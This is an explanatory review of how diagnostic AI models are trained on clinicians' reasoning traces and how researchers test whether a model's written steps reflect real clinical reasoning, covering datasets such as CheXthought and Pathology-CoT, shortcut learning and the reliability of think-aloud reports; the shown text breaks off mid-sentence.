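# Training diagnostic AI on clinicians' reasoning traces, and testing whether it follows clinical steps

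## Diagnostic reasoning and what it means for a model to follow it

A diagnostic model is an AI system that takes in a patient's findings (symptoms, measurements, scans) and returns a diagnosis, or a ranked list of possible ones called a differential diagnosis. Developers usually train such a model on past cases, each paired with its correct diagnosis. Some developers add reasoning traces, which are step-by-step records of how someone got from a case's findings to a diagnosis. A clinician may speak or write the trace, researchers may extract it from a published case report, or a language model may write it. A model trained on traces gives its diagnosis with a written account of the steps towards it.

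Such an account is easy to mistake for an explanation. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of medical language models, distinguishes the "reasoning outcome" (the conclusion) from the "reasoning behaviour" (the flow of logic that leads to it), and finds that the vast majority of work examines only the outcome. Judging the behaviour requires some idea of how clinicians reason, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s.

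### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman becomes short of breath ten days after a hip replacement. Her resting heart rate is 108 beats a minute, which is fast. She has a fever and a productive cough (one that brings up phlegm). Her chest X-ray shows consolidation, a patch of lung where fluid has filled the air spaces. One calf is swollen and tender. The two most important conditions to consider are pneumonia, an infection of the lung, and pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the arteries of the lung, usually from a vein in the leg.

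According to Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis*, a clinician forms a few hypotheses early instead of first gathering every possible fact about the patient. The clinician then works out what else should be present if each hypothesis were true, and looks for those findings. This is called hypothetico-deductive reasoning. Researchers first documented it by having physicians and students think aloud while they examined people playing patients. According to Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, the students reasoned in the same way as the experts, but the experts had better hypotheses. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, add that hypothetico-deductive reasoning is often taught as an ideal, and that other accounts may better describe real work under time pressure.

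The search pays off only where a finding discriminates between the hypotheses. Bayes's theorem makes this exact:

odds after the finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the finding occurs in people with the disease, divided by how often it occurs in people without it. Suppose, for illustration, that embolism starts at a probability of 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and that a swollen, tender calf is three times as common in patients with an embolism as in comparable patients without one. Finding such a calf raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Breathlessness is much less useful for telling the two conditions apart, because both cause it. The theorem sets out how people should revise their opinions, but Elstein and Schwarz report that people revise them less than it requires, and guess that only a minority of clinicians use it day to day.

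Choosing what to look for next is therefore part of the diagnosis. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* describes a common error called premature closure, which is settling on an answer before gathering enough evidence to rule out the alternatives. With this patient, it would mean seeing the consolidation, writing "pneumonia" and never examining her legs.

Early hypotheses may come from illness scripts, which are physicians' knowledge of what makes a disease more likely, what goes wrong in the body and what signs result. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015), in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, give the example of a young woman whose one-sided headache immediately brings a migraine script to a physician's mind. An unexpected fever then brings up a rival script for brain abscess, and the physician has to weigh the two.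 In the hip patient, the calf finding likewise brings up a rival script, because it does not fit pneumonia but does fit embolism, which is more likely after recent surgery.

Dual-process theory, the dominant model today, distinguishes two kinds of thinking: a fast, intuitive mode based on recognising patterns (System 1) and a slow, analytical one (System 2). In a recent review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) writes that experts use both, and that part of their skill lies in moving between rapid recognition and deliberate checking.

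Written out, a clinician's work on the hip patient might look like this. The trace is constructed for illustration; no clinician recorded it.

1. She has new breathlessness and a fast heart rate ten days after a hip replacement. Recent surgery makes a clot more likely.
2. The main possibilities are pneumonia and pulmonary embolism.
3. Fever, productive cough and consolidation on the X-ray all fit pneumonia, and embolism explains the three together less well.
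4. Pneumonia does not explain the swollen, tender calf. A clot in the leg would, and part of it could have reached the lung.
5. Pneumonia is more likely, but embolism is too dangerous and too plausible to leave open. It must be excluded, with a CT scan of the lung arteries as the test that can settle it.

Step 5 follows ordinary practice. Under the 2026 American guideline, as summarised in Endovascular Today's *AHA/ACC Issue First Acute PE Guidelines With New Clinical Classification System*, clinicians first estimate the probability of embolism, taking into account factors such as recent surgery. A points score can help. If the estimate is below 50%, they order a D-dimer blood test. If D-dimer is raised, or the estimate was above 50% to begin with, they order imaging, mainly CT pulmonary angiography. The correct answer for this patient is therefore that pneumonia is the leading diagnosis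 and embolism still has to be excluded.

### What a language model does with a case

A language model is a program that uses the text so far to compute the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training on a vast body of text adjusts the model's parameters, the very large set of values used in this computation, to make its predictions more accurate. A vision-language model also takes images as input.

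A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Users first obtained it by prompting the model for the steps. Developers now also train models to write long chains of thought, and Sim and Chen trace how such training often begins with supervised fine-tuning. In this method, developers further train an existing model on examples that pair an input with the output they want. For the hip patient, the input would be her description, and the output could be either the answer alone or the five steps followed by the answer. Either way, the training only makes the example output more probable given the input.

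The model computes its answer from all the preceding text, which includes the five steps and the original description of the patient. It can therefore use the steps, or bypass them and work directly from the description. A reader who sees only the finished text cannot tell which it did.

### Agreement, responsiveness and dependence

"The model follows clinical reasoning" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

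Agreement means that the model's written steps match clinicians' written steps. For the hip patient, one would check whether the model treats her operation as a reason to suspect a clot, and whether it states that pneumonia doesn't explain the findings in her calf. The comparison has to allow for some variation, because illness scripts differ between clinicians and, as Lubarsky and colleagues point out, experts often approach similar problems in different ways. A model can depart from the trace above and still match what another competent doctor would have written.

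Responsiveness means that the steps and the diagnosis change when the relevant findings change. If the same woman had two normal calves and no operation, embolism should become less prominent and step 4 should disappear. If instead she had no fever, cough or consolidation, embolism should rank first. Changing the name of the hospital should not affect the steps or the diagnosis.

Dependence means that the model uses the steps to reach the diagnosis. Researchers can test this by keeping the patient's case details the same and changing the reasoning, for instance by rewriting step 4 to describe both calves as normal. If the model was using that step, it should now rate embolism as less likely. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer, so showing that it is faithful means showing that the answer depends on the steps.

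A model can be right about this patient without any of the three. For example, a model that writes "pneumonia; exclude pulmonary embolism" for every breathless adult inpatient would score full marks on her case, even though it writes no steps and would give the same answer if her calves were normal.

Real models are less crude, but their test scores also don't show whether they followed the diagnostic steps. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined six sets of multiple-choice questions built around medical images. The open models tested averaged 62.63% with the image, the text and the answer options, and still reached 53.96% without the image. Some of that second score is legitimate, because the text contains clinical facts, but the same models got 29.71% from the answer options alone. *DrVD-Bench* (2025) found a related mismatch in OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On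 CT scans, both scored only 28% on questions about the lesion itself, but they named the correct diagnosis 52% and 71% of the time, respectively. The models could therefore reach a correct diagnosis without reading the lesion correctly, although the two tasks differ in difficulty and their scores are not strictly comparable.

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* that a correct answer cannot show that a model used the image unless someone varies the image. When they digitally removed the lesion, nine commercial models still reported the finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of the altered images.

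Conversely, a model can write perfect steps without using them. A model fine-tuned on thousands of traces learns what traces look like. It might choose its answer from the X-ray alone and still produce step 4, because traces about patients with recent surgery tend to include a sentence about the calf. The model would then show complete agreement without dependence. Responsiveness would not show dependence either, because the model could compute both the sentence about the calf and the diagnosis directly from the case description. The two would then change together even though neither leads to the other. A diagnosis can also depend entirely on written steps that no clinician would accept.

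### Pattern recognition and shortcuts

One objection to requiring models to follow clinical steps is that experts often do not follow them either. Elstein and Schwarz report that experienced physicians frequently test no explicit hypotheses in familiar situations and seem to reserve hypothesis testing for difficult cases. Schmidt and Mamede cite research showing that radiologists can detect abnormalities with around 70% accuracy in a fifth of a second. *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* notes that clinicians are not fully aware of the steps they do take. A trace is therefore at best a partial record of its author's thinking.

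The objection is valid up to a point, and it means we can't treat speed or intuition as a fault. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) gave written cases to 117 doctors training in internal medicine. On average, the doctors took 115 seconds over the cases they got right and 129 seconds over those they got wrong. The study compared each doctor's times with their own, so the difference can't be explained by better doctors being quicker. Easy cases probably account for part of the difference, so the result isn't a reason to hurry, but it does show that a quick diagnosis is not a sign of a bad one. Sánchez likewise finds that the research does not support blaming diagnostic errors mainly on fast thinking, since gaps in knowledge contribute about as much as cognitive biases.

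An expert's intuition deserves respect when it responds to relevant evidence. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* argues that some of experienced family doctors' snap judgements can be trusted because these doctors have learned over many patients which findings most reliably reduce uncertainty. A doctor who glances at the hip patient and thinks "embolism" because of the calf and the operation relies on the same evidence as the five-step trace. The useful distinction is between clinically relevant evidence and shortcuts, which are features that predict the diagnosis in the data but that a clinician would not accept as evidence for it. Doctors can rely on shortcuts too. Schmidt and Mamede describe experiments in which an irrelevant resemblance to an earlier patient, such as having the same occupation, swayed the diagnosis.

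In the best-known demonstration in medical AI, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers (an older type of model that returns a probability and no text) on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. They measured performance by the area under the curve, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861. The trained classifier scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

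To test whether the difference between hospitals was responsible, they built training sets that varied only in how common pneumonia was at each site. With equal rates, the classifier did about as well at the third system (0.732) as at the first two (0.739). When they made pneumonia about a hundred times as common at Mount Sinai, the score rose to 0.899 at the first two systems but was 0.641 at the third. The classifier's higher score did not reflect better recognition of pneumonia, which may even have got worse, although the estimates for the third system are imprecise because it had few positive cases.

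A similar problem could arise with the hip patient. If she is too unwell to leave the ward, staff will X-ray her with a portable scanner, and Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to associate portable scanners with pneumonia. The model would then correctly name pneumonia as her leading diagnosis, but because of the scanner rather than the state of her lungs. Even the consolidation is not enough by itself, since doctors diagnose pneumonia only when the clinical picture also fits.

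A list of forbidden features can't define in advance what counts as a shortcut. Wang and colleagues insist on judging each case separately, because a chest tube may give away the answer to one question and be the subject of another. The recent operation is good evidence for embolism in this patient, but a model that answered "embolism" whenever the word "replacement" appeared would be taking a shortcut.

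Testing a model at a new hospital catches only some shortcuts. Hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) with chest tubes, so a model that detects the tube could do well at many sites and still miss an untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays and likewise concluded that good results on outside data do not ensure that a model relies on signs of disease.

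## Recording clinicians as they work through cases

Hospitals store clinicians' conclusions but very little about how they reached them. A radiologist reading the hip patient's chest X-ray might dictate "consolidation, likely pneumonia." The report would not show which part of the image the radiologist examined first, or whether they considered a clot. Pathologists diagnose disease from thin slices of tissue. DeepTech深科技's *对话宾大黄治* (2026), a Chinese-language interview with the pathology researcher Zhi Huang, notes that their reports also keep the conclusion but not where they looked, how far they zoomed in or why they decided as they did.

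Researchers who want the missing reasoning have to make a special effort to record it. Some ask clinicians to talk or type as they work. Others log what clinicians do on screen, track their eye movements, or have a language model draft the reasoning for clinicians to correct. The choice of method matters because a model can learn from a trace only what the method captured.

### Speaking and typing

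The largest set of spoken traces covers chest X-rays. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) collected 103,592 traces from 501 clinicians in 71 countries, including qualified radiologists, residents (doctors training in the specialty) and fellows (who have finished that training and are specialising further). They read 50,312 X-rays from CheXpert Plus, which pairs each X-ray with the radiologist's original report.

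Each contributor spoke into a computer's microphone while dragging the cursor over the part of the image they were describing. Speech-recognition software with an added radiology vocabulary transcribed the words, and the platform linked each cursor mark to the accompanying words. For the hip patient, a trace would contain a sentence about consolidation and the coordinates of the patch. The median trace has 117 words and 66 coordinates.

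Contributors did not talk freely. The platform gave them a template with seven components:

1. image quality, and the order in which they searched the image
2. lines, tubes and other devices
3. observations, including structures that look normal
4. sources of uncertainty
5. final findings, with the visual evidence for each
6. changes since earlier X-rays
7. recommended follow-up

The main gain over a formal report is that contributors express uncertainty and justify their conclusions, which a report compresses or omits. But a template also shapes what people say. Contributors marked devices within their first four coordinates in 65% of cases, and pneumonia in only 4–5%. Sharma and colleagues relate this order to how conspicuous each finding is, but it could equally reflect the template, which asks about devices second and findings later. They acknowledge that the template's structure may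 have affected the natural variety of experts' reasoning.

Contributors then corrected their own transcripts. This removes speech-recognition errors, but it also lets them delete wrong first guesses, which are part of how people reach a diagnosis. The platform rejected empty or uninformative submissions. If a contributor spoke another language and gave no English version, Google's Gemini 3 Pro translated the trace and a native speaker checked it. Twenty senior radiologists then each reviewed a share of the traces for fidelity to the original reasoning. They could compare a trace with the image, but not with what its author had been thinking.

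The traces may not all be independent readings, because the platform let contributors open the original report in a side panel after about two minutes. This was meant to mirror practice, where radiologists form their own impression before consulting a colleague or an earlier report. The median trace took 5.3 minutes, so contributors usually had time to read the report before they finished. They did not just copy it, since only 37.4% of traces mentioned pneumonia when the report did. But a trace could still include a step taken from the report as though the reader had seen it in the image.

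The 103,592 traces took a mean of 6.9 minutes each, or about 11,900 hours in total. That is roughly six years of full-time work for one person, or 24 hours for each contributor, not counting any review. The traces record how people read one kind of image, the chest X-ray. It doesn't show the hip patient's calf, so a reader could include the step that raises the possibility of embolism only if they also knew her history and examination findings. Some clinical context was on file for 81.7% of the images, and contributors referred to it in 54.9% of the traces for those images.

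Typing an explanation takes even longer than dictating it. In *Pathology-CoT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) timed two users as they explained why they would zoom in on part of a tissue slide and what they found there. One took nearly twice as long to type the explanation as to dictate it, and the other took about a third longer. Typing produces clean text with no transcription errors, but it occupies the hands that would otherwise be moving around the image and makes it even easier to compose a tidy argument after the fact.

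### Logs of viewing behaviour

Viewing software can record how pathologists examine a slide without their having to say anything. A digitised tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, too many to view at once in full detail, so pathologists move around it, seeing one rectangular area, or viewport, at a time. In *Robust ROI Detection in Whole Slide Images Guided by Pathologists' Viewing Patterns*, a web viewer automatically stored the coordinates, zoom level and time of each viewport while pathologists examined skin samples.

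These logs are easy to collect but hard to use. For *Pathology-CoT*, eight pathologists at Stanford looked for bowel cancer that had spread to nearby lymph nodes. The software recorded 10.6 hours of their work on 137 slides, taking about ten readings a second while they moved around a slide. It logged on average 257 viewport events per slide. Giving a vision-language model an image for every event would take more than 500,000 tokens, the small units into which such a model divides its input, and much of that input would be noise.

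The team's software, the AI Session Recorder, therefore reduces the stream to two commands, inspired by the fixed lenses of a microscope:

- **Inspect** is a broad look. The recorder logs one when the viewport stays still for more than one second, or pans continuously for more than two.
- **Peek** is a quick look at individual cells. The recorder logs one when the pathologist zooms rapidly to the slide's full resolution, and keeps the central square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

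It then discards low-magnification overviews and merges any two views whose shared area is more than 80% of the area they cover together. If it still has to choose between views, it favours the more magnified one. Last, it rounds each magnification to that of a standard lens, so a view at 12× becomes a "10× inspect". The dataset has 5,222 rounds from 921 viewing sessions, an average of fewer than six per session. Each zoom takes two rounds, one for the decision to zoom and one for what the pathologist finds, so the dataset typically keeps about three zooms per session.

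This process discards part of the pathologist's search. In Live Science's *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists may be better at spotting cancer* (2026), Huang, who led the work, compares a pathologist to a search-and-rescue helicopter that scans the landscape before swooping in. The recorder leaves out most of the scanning that comes before a closer look. Its time thresholds are also guesses about attention. A two-second pause over a clump of cells may mean that the pathologist suspected cancer, wanted to rule it out, or looked up to answer a colleague.

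The dataset has grown since the preprint, which reported 10.6 hours of recordings from eight people at Stanford. Huang told DeepTech深科技 that the team had recorded 16 pathologists at the University of Pennsylvania for about 1,028 minutes, or 17 hours. Live Science reports that the study appeared in *Nature* in July 2026, but DeepTech credits a diagram of the same recording framework to *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, a separate journal from the same publisher. DeepTech is probably right, because it reproduces the diagram itself. The diagram's caption closely matches one in the preprint, so the article appears to be the preprint's journal version.

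Even 17 hours is very little compared with CheXthought's 11,900. Huang acknowledges that the amount is small and points to the cost of pathologists' time. Logging could in principle avoid that cost, because it can run during routine work with no extra effort from the pathologist. A hospital would first have to pay for some engineering, because each brand of viewing software stores its logs differently.

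### Eye tracking

A viewport log shows what was on the screen, but not which part of it the clinician was looking at. *Measuring and predicting where and when pathologists focus their visual attention* (2026) used viewport logs to follow 43 pathologists across 123 slides, and treated the places where the viewport settled as stand-ins for fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. An eye tracker measures fixations directly and also picks up glances that a clinician would never think to mention, which a microphone or cursor can't record.

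Researchers have mostly used gaze to show a model where to look. Pathologists usually do this by outlining diseased tissue pixel by pixel, which takes them a great deal of time, as Nan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep learning quantifies pathologists' visual patterns for whole slide image diagnosis*. *Decoding Expertise from Pathologists' Diagnostic Processes on Whole Slide Images* proposes using gaze instead. *Pathologists' Routine Fixations Can Be Used to Supervise Lymph Node Deep Learning Models* tested this with ten pathologists, who each viewed 60 slides while an eye tracker recorded their gaze as training data.

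Eye tracking requires the clinician to sit in front of a particular device, which keeps the number of readers low. Sharma and colleagues list two earlier eye-tracking datasets for chest X-rays, one with five radiologists reading 2,616 images and one with a single radiologist reading 1,083. They chose cursor tracing because it works in any browser, but they acknowledge that it doesn't reproduce eye movements. Readers use the cursor to mark what they mean to point out, while their eyes also land on things they never consciously consider.

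A more basic limitation of gaze data is that people can look at something without recognising it. In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for small nodules and hid a picture of a gorilla, many times the size of a nodule, in the last scan. Twenty did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. A trace made only of fixations would record that the radiologist examined the right place but not what they took the object to be, so it cannot supply the part of a diagnosis that links a finding to a disease.

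### Correcting a machine's draft

Neither the logs nor the gaze data include reasons, so Wang, Wu and colleagues had a vision-language model write them. For each inspect or peek, a model such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received a task description, an image of the region and a close-up of its centre. If the pathologist had spoken during the recording, the model could also receive a transcript. It then drafted an account of why an expert would look there and what the region shows. Two pathologists who were not among the eight reviewed the drafts and could accept the text, edit it, or mark a zoom as unnecessary.

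This is far quicker than composing an explanation. The timing study gave these averages, in seconds per round:

| Task | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a draft unchanged | 12.1 | 9.7 |
| Edit a draft | 55.5 | 40.2 |
| All drafts, edited or not | 18.8 | 16.3 |
| Dictate from scratch | 56.7 | 64.9 |
| Type from scratch | 106.2 | 85.2 |

Checking drafts was thus five to six times as fast as typing and three to four times as fast as dictating. Elsewhere, the preprint gives a speed-up of 8.6 times, close to the ratio for drafts that needed no changes. The users left over 80% of the drafts unedited. This is consistent with the averages in the table, which imply that the first user edited about 15% of drafts and the second about 22%.

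A high acceptance rate could mean that the drafts were right, but it could also mean that the reviewers were anchoring, that is, letting the draft set their opinion and adjusting it too little. Wang, Wu and colleagues raise this risk, and the timings make it harder to dismiss. An inspect comes with 152 words of description on average and a peek with 82. At an ordinary silent reading speed of 240 words a minute, these would take 38 and 20 seconds to read. At the speeds in the table, the users would pass both rounds of an unedited zoom in about 24 and 19 seconds. Experts can skim familiar prose, but this leaves little time to check each statement against the tissue.

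Experiments on diagnosis suggest that the danger is real. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These percentages do not carry over to Pathology-CoT, because picking a grade differs from editing a paragraph, but they show that expertise reduces the influence of a wrong suggestion without removing it. Researchers could measure the effect on traces directly by planting errors in some of the drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch.

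Even careful reviewers could judge only whether a reason was medically sound, not whether it was the recorded pathologist's own reason, because they were different people. Suppose a pathologist zoomed in on the edge of a lymph node because of a faint change in colour, and the model wrote that the cells there looked disorganised. If both were true of the tissue, a reviewer would rightly accept the draft, but the trace would still misreport why the pathologist zoomed in. Wang, Wu and colleagues describe the dataset as capturing the thinking process of expert pathologists. That is fair for the choice of where to look, but the reasons are mostly text that a model wrote and a clinician found acceptable. They draw on the pathologist's own words only where someone recorded a comment.

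Recording clinicians' reasoning in intensive care is a different problem because the evidence is a long, fast-changing patient record. In *Teaching LLMs How ICU Physicians Approach Clinical Reasoning Through OMOP-Aligned Retrieval*, Contreras, Siegel and colleagues (2026) worked with 19 clinicians on a dataset called ICU-REACT. OMOP is a shared format for health records. The dataset is meant to teach a model to retrieve the relevant entries as well as to reason about them. For the hip patient, that would add a step that her five-step trace leaves out, which is finding the operation in her notes before using it as evidence.

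The abstract calls the method a "clinician-in-the-loop framework", which could mean that clinicians wrote each trace, rewrote a model's attempt, or approved it with a click. The phrase also leaves open how the team selected cases and whether a second clinician checked the first one's work. These details affect how useful the traces are. If the team favoured cases with a clear answer, for instance, the traces would contain little of the hesitation that real intensive care involves. Without these details, it is hard to tell how much of the reasoning came from the 19 clinicians.

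### Whether a spoken trace reports real thinking

Dictation seems to avoid these difficulties because clinicians describe their own reasoning, but psychologists have argued for half a century about how far to trust such descriptions.

In *Telling more than we can know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one study, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an onlooker would. Such explanations can be correct, but mainly when the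 true cause is noticeable and is something people expect to matter.

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal reports as data* that the accuracy of such reports depends on what people are asked and when. People can report what they are attending to at the time, and in the evidence Ericsson and Simon reviewed, saying it aloud slowed people down but didn't change the course of their thinking. Reports become unreliable when the experimenter asks about something the person never attended to, asks after the memory has faded, or asks for explanations. Participants in the stockings study had to explain a choice after making it. Ericsson and Simon also accepted a limit that matters for medicine. With practice, steps become automatic and drop out of attention, so an expert may be unable to report steps that a beginner can.

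In medicine, thinking aloud works well for showing which hypotheses a doctor is considering and what the doctor looks for next, but less well for showing why a hypothesis came to mind. Ericsson and Simon had predicted this limit, and Boshuizen and Schmidt (1992) found it in *On the role of biomedical knowledge in clinical reasoning by experts, intermediates and novices*, where they asked people at different stages of medical training to think aloud about a case. Experienced doctors mentioned less of the underlying biology than less experienced participants did, although their explanations afterwards showed that they knew more of it. They had apparently compressed long chains of biology into a few clinical concepts, so an expert's spoken trace can have gaps where their expertise is greatest.

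By Ericsson and Simon's standard, CheXthought falls somewhere between thinking aloud and explaining. Its contributors spoke while looking at the image, which is closer to thinking aloud. But the instructions asked them to be as comprehensive as possible and to give the reasoning behind their conclusions, and the template required a justification for each final finding. Asking people to explain their thinking can change it. Spending more than five minutes on one X-ray, far longer than radiologists usually do, can also change it.

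The two positions are easier to reconcile for diagnosis than they first appear. Both imply that when a doctor says a swollen calf made them suspect a clot, the statement deserves some credence, because the doctor was paying attention to the calf and it is an obvious reason for the suspicion. Both also imply that doctors' reports are less reliable about influences they don't notice. For example, a doctor is unlikely to mention that the patient's occupation reminded them of an earlier case. Spoken traces are therefore likely to be most accurate about textbook evidence and to leave out clinicians' own shortcuts.

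This may even be an advantage for training, since a model shouldn't copy the influence of a patient's occupation. But when a model's steps match a spoken trace, that shows only that they match the clinician's explanation of the diagnosis, which may differ in part from how the clinician reached it.

### Whose steps to follow

CheXthought gave most images to two readers and some to as many as 36, so it also shows how much their accounts differ. Sharma and colleagues compared the traces using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. Pairs of traces for the same image averaged 0.350. The score falls whenever two people use different wording, order or amounts of detail, so two readers who saw the same consolidation for the same reasons could easily get a low score.

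Agreement about the findings is more informative. The usual measure is kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across 22,712 images with more than one reading, the values ran from 0.23 to 0.92:

| Finding | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.92 |
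| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.90 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.89 |
| Consolidation | 0.61 |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 |
| Other changes to the lung's lining | 0.23 |

Suppose two readers each report a finding on 10% of images. When one reports it, the other also does about 93% of the time if their kappa is 0.92, but only 37% of the time if it is 0.30.

The low value for pneumonia matters for a patient like the one with the new hip. Readers of her image would probably agree more about the consolidation than about whether to call it pneumonia, which depends on the rest of the clinical picture. Sharma and colleagues likewise attribute most of the disagreement to unclear definitions of the labels, and find that rare conditions do not necessarily produce low agreement. The high values also need some caution, because readers of the same image could all consult the same original report, which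 would raise their agreement. On a separate set of 300 images, the average disagreement about pneumothorax was 37.6%, higher than for pneumonia, which is hard to reconcile with a kappa of 0.92.

Developers who want a single standard might follow the most senior readers. Qualified radiologists agreed with one another more (kappa 0.79) than the most junior residents did (0.68), but the qualified radiologists wrote only 34.5% of the traces, while residents wrote 56%. Developers might instead keep the readers whose findings best match the original report, but this would favour different people. Fellows matched the report most closely, at 71.2%, and qualified radiologists least closely, at 61.4%. Since the report is one radiologist's opinion, these figures can't show which group was right. A later test can sometimes settle the question, as a CT scan of the hip patient's lung arteries would for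 a reader who worried about embolism, although a reader can be right for a bad reason.

How readers search an image may affect how well they read it. Sharma and colleagues sorted the cursor paths into three patterns of search. Readers who covered the image broadly, visiting about 12 of its 16 zones on average, matched the original report 78.2% of the time. Those who stayed within about six zones matched it 68.3% of the time. The images themselves might explain some of this difference, because a reader may search an obvious case less widely. Still, the difference gives developers a reason not to treat every path as equally good.

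The other option is to combine different pathologists' observations. Huang told DeepTech that his team does this to find the regions most likely to matter, and that its research does not yet focus on why the pathologists' habits differ. Combining is reasonable for locations. If three pathologists each zoom in on a different suspicious spot, a model can usefully learn to check all three. The order of the regions may not matter much either when the task is to find cancer in a lymph node. The team's model did about as well with the regions in forward, reverse or random order. Wang, Wu and colleagues warn that this may not hold for tasks such as grading prostate cancer, where the path across the slide can be part of the diagnosis.

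Reasons do not combine so easily. Imagine that three doctors consider whether the hip patient has pneumonia, and that each requires both consolidation on the X-ray and signs of infection:

| | Consolidation? | Signs of infection? | Pneumonia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor B | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Doctor B thinks the fever comes from the clot, since clots can cause fever, and that the shadow is lung tissue the clot has damaged. Doctor C thinks that she has an infection of the airways and that the shadow is a partly collapsed piece of lung. A developer who merged their traces by taking the majority view at each step would conclude that she has consolidation and an infection, and therefore pneumonia, which two of the three doctors rejected. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the developer used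 the majority diagnosis instead, the steps in the merged trace would contradict its conclusion.

Merging the traces would also hide a disagreement that is useful for this patient. Doctors B and C both doubt pneumonia, but B's doubt is a reason to order the CT scan of her lung arteries at once, while C's points to a less urgent problem. CheXthought keeps each reader's trace separate, so a developer can see when readers disagreed about an image and where their reasoning diverged.

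## Extracting reasoning from case reports, records and guidelines

Few developers can pay for the 11,900 hours of clinicians' time that CheXthought took, so many use text that clinicians have already written, even though most of it omits the reasoning. Few notes come with reasoning that physicians added later. The closest earlier dataset cited in *MERLIN-DDx* (Frick, Fast and colleagues, 2026) has only 511 such notes.

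Some developers look for the less common texts in which clinicians explain their reasoning. Others have a language model supply the missing steps and check its answers against the patient's record. A few start from published guidelines, which state the logic explicitly but don't describe individual patients.

### Case reports

A case report is a journal article about one patient, usually someone with a rare or puzzling disease. The authors often go through the diagnoses they considered and say why they rejected them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, turned such articles into diagnostic questions, each with a list of the authors' reasons:

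1. They collected 98,994 case reports from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles.
2. They dropped every report that did not contain the word "differential", which left 28,313.
3. OpenAI's o4-mini split each report into a case presentation, a numbered list of diagnostic reasons with quotations, and a final diagnosis. The model also had to choose a cut-off point, so that the presentation would not give the diagnosis away.
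4. The same model scored each report on criteria that clinicians had drawn up, such as how openly the authors explained their reasoning. Wu and colleagues removed reports with major gaps in the presentation, fewer than two plausible alternatives or no stated diagnosis. This left 19,428.
5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each question with its source article, and they discarded every question it flagged. This left 14,489.

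They set aside 897 of these for testing, all of which o4-mini scored highly for open reasoning and for the need to combine several pieces of evidence.

Clinicians checked only the finished cases. Four board-certified physicians reviewed 100 chosen at random, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each. At that pace, reviewing the whole dataset would take 2,400 to 4,800 hours. They found invented details in 2% of the cases. In 8%, the diagnosis did not match the article or did not reasonably follow from the presentation. In 7%, the listed reasons were unfaithful to the article or clinically irrelevant. If the 8% rate holds for the whole dataset, about 1,160 questions have a faulty diagnosis, but with a sample of 100 the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

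These are good results for a largely automatic process. But the physicians compared each question with its article, so they could not tell whether the article accurately describes how its authors reached the diagnosis.

To turn each numbered list into a trace that a model could learn to write, Wu and colleagues had a model "stitch" it into continuous prose without adding anything. They used the same model they were about to fine-tune, because a stronger one might have added medical knowledge of its own. In one example, clinicians had considered a benign tumour and a cyst before settling on abscesses of the Bartholin's glands, which lie beside the vaginal opening. The stitched trace joins their three points almost word for word. Although a model arranged the text, the trace is still expert-derived because the reasons came from clinicians.

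### Hospital records with checked answers

Frick and colleagues used 10,400 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised American hospital records. Every patient had come in with one of seven complaints, such as breathlessness or chest pain. The records contain little reasoning to extract, so the researchers had three language models write it. Traces that a model writes without a clinician are called synthetic.

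To check the models' work, Frick and colleagues used WikiDoc, a medical encyclopedia that its users edit. For each complaint, WikiDoc has a table of possible diseases and the signs and symptoms of each. The team matched each patient's discharge diagnosis to a row of the table, then had the models work through the case in four stages:

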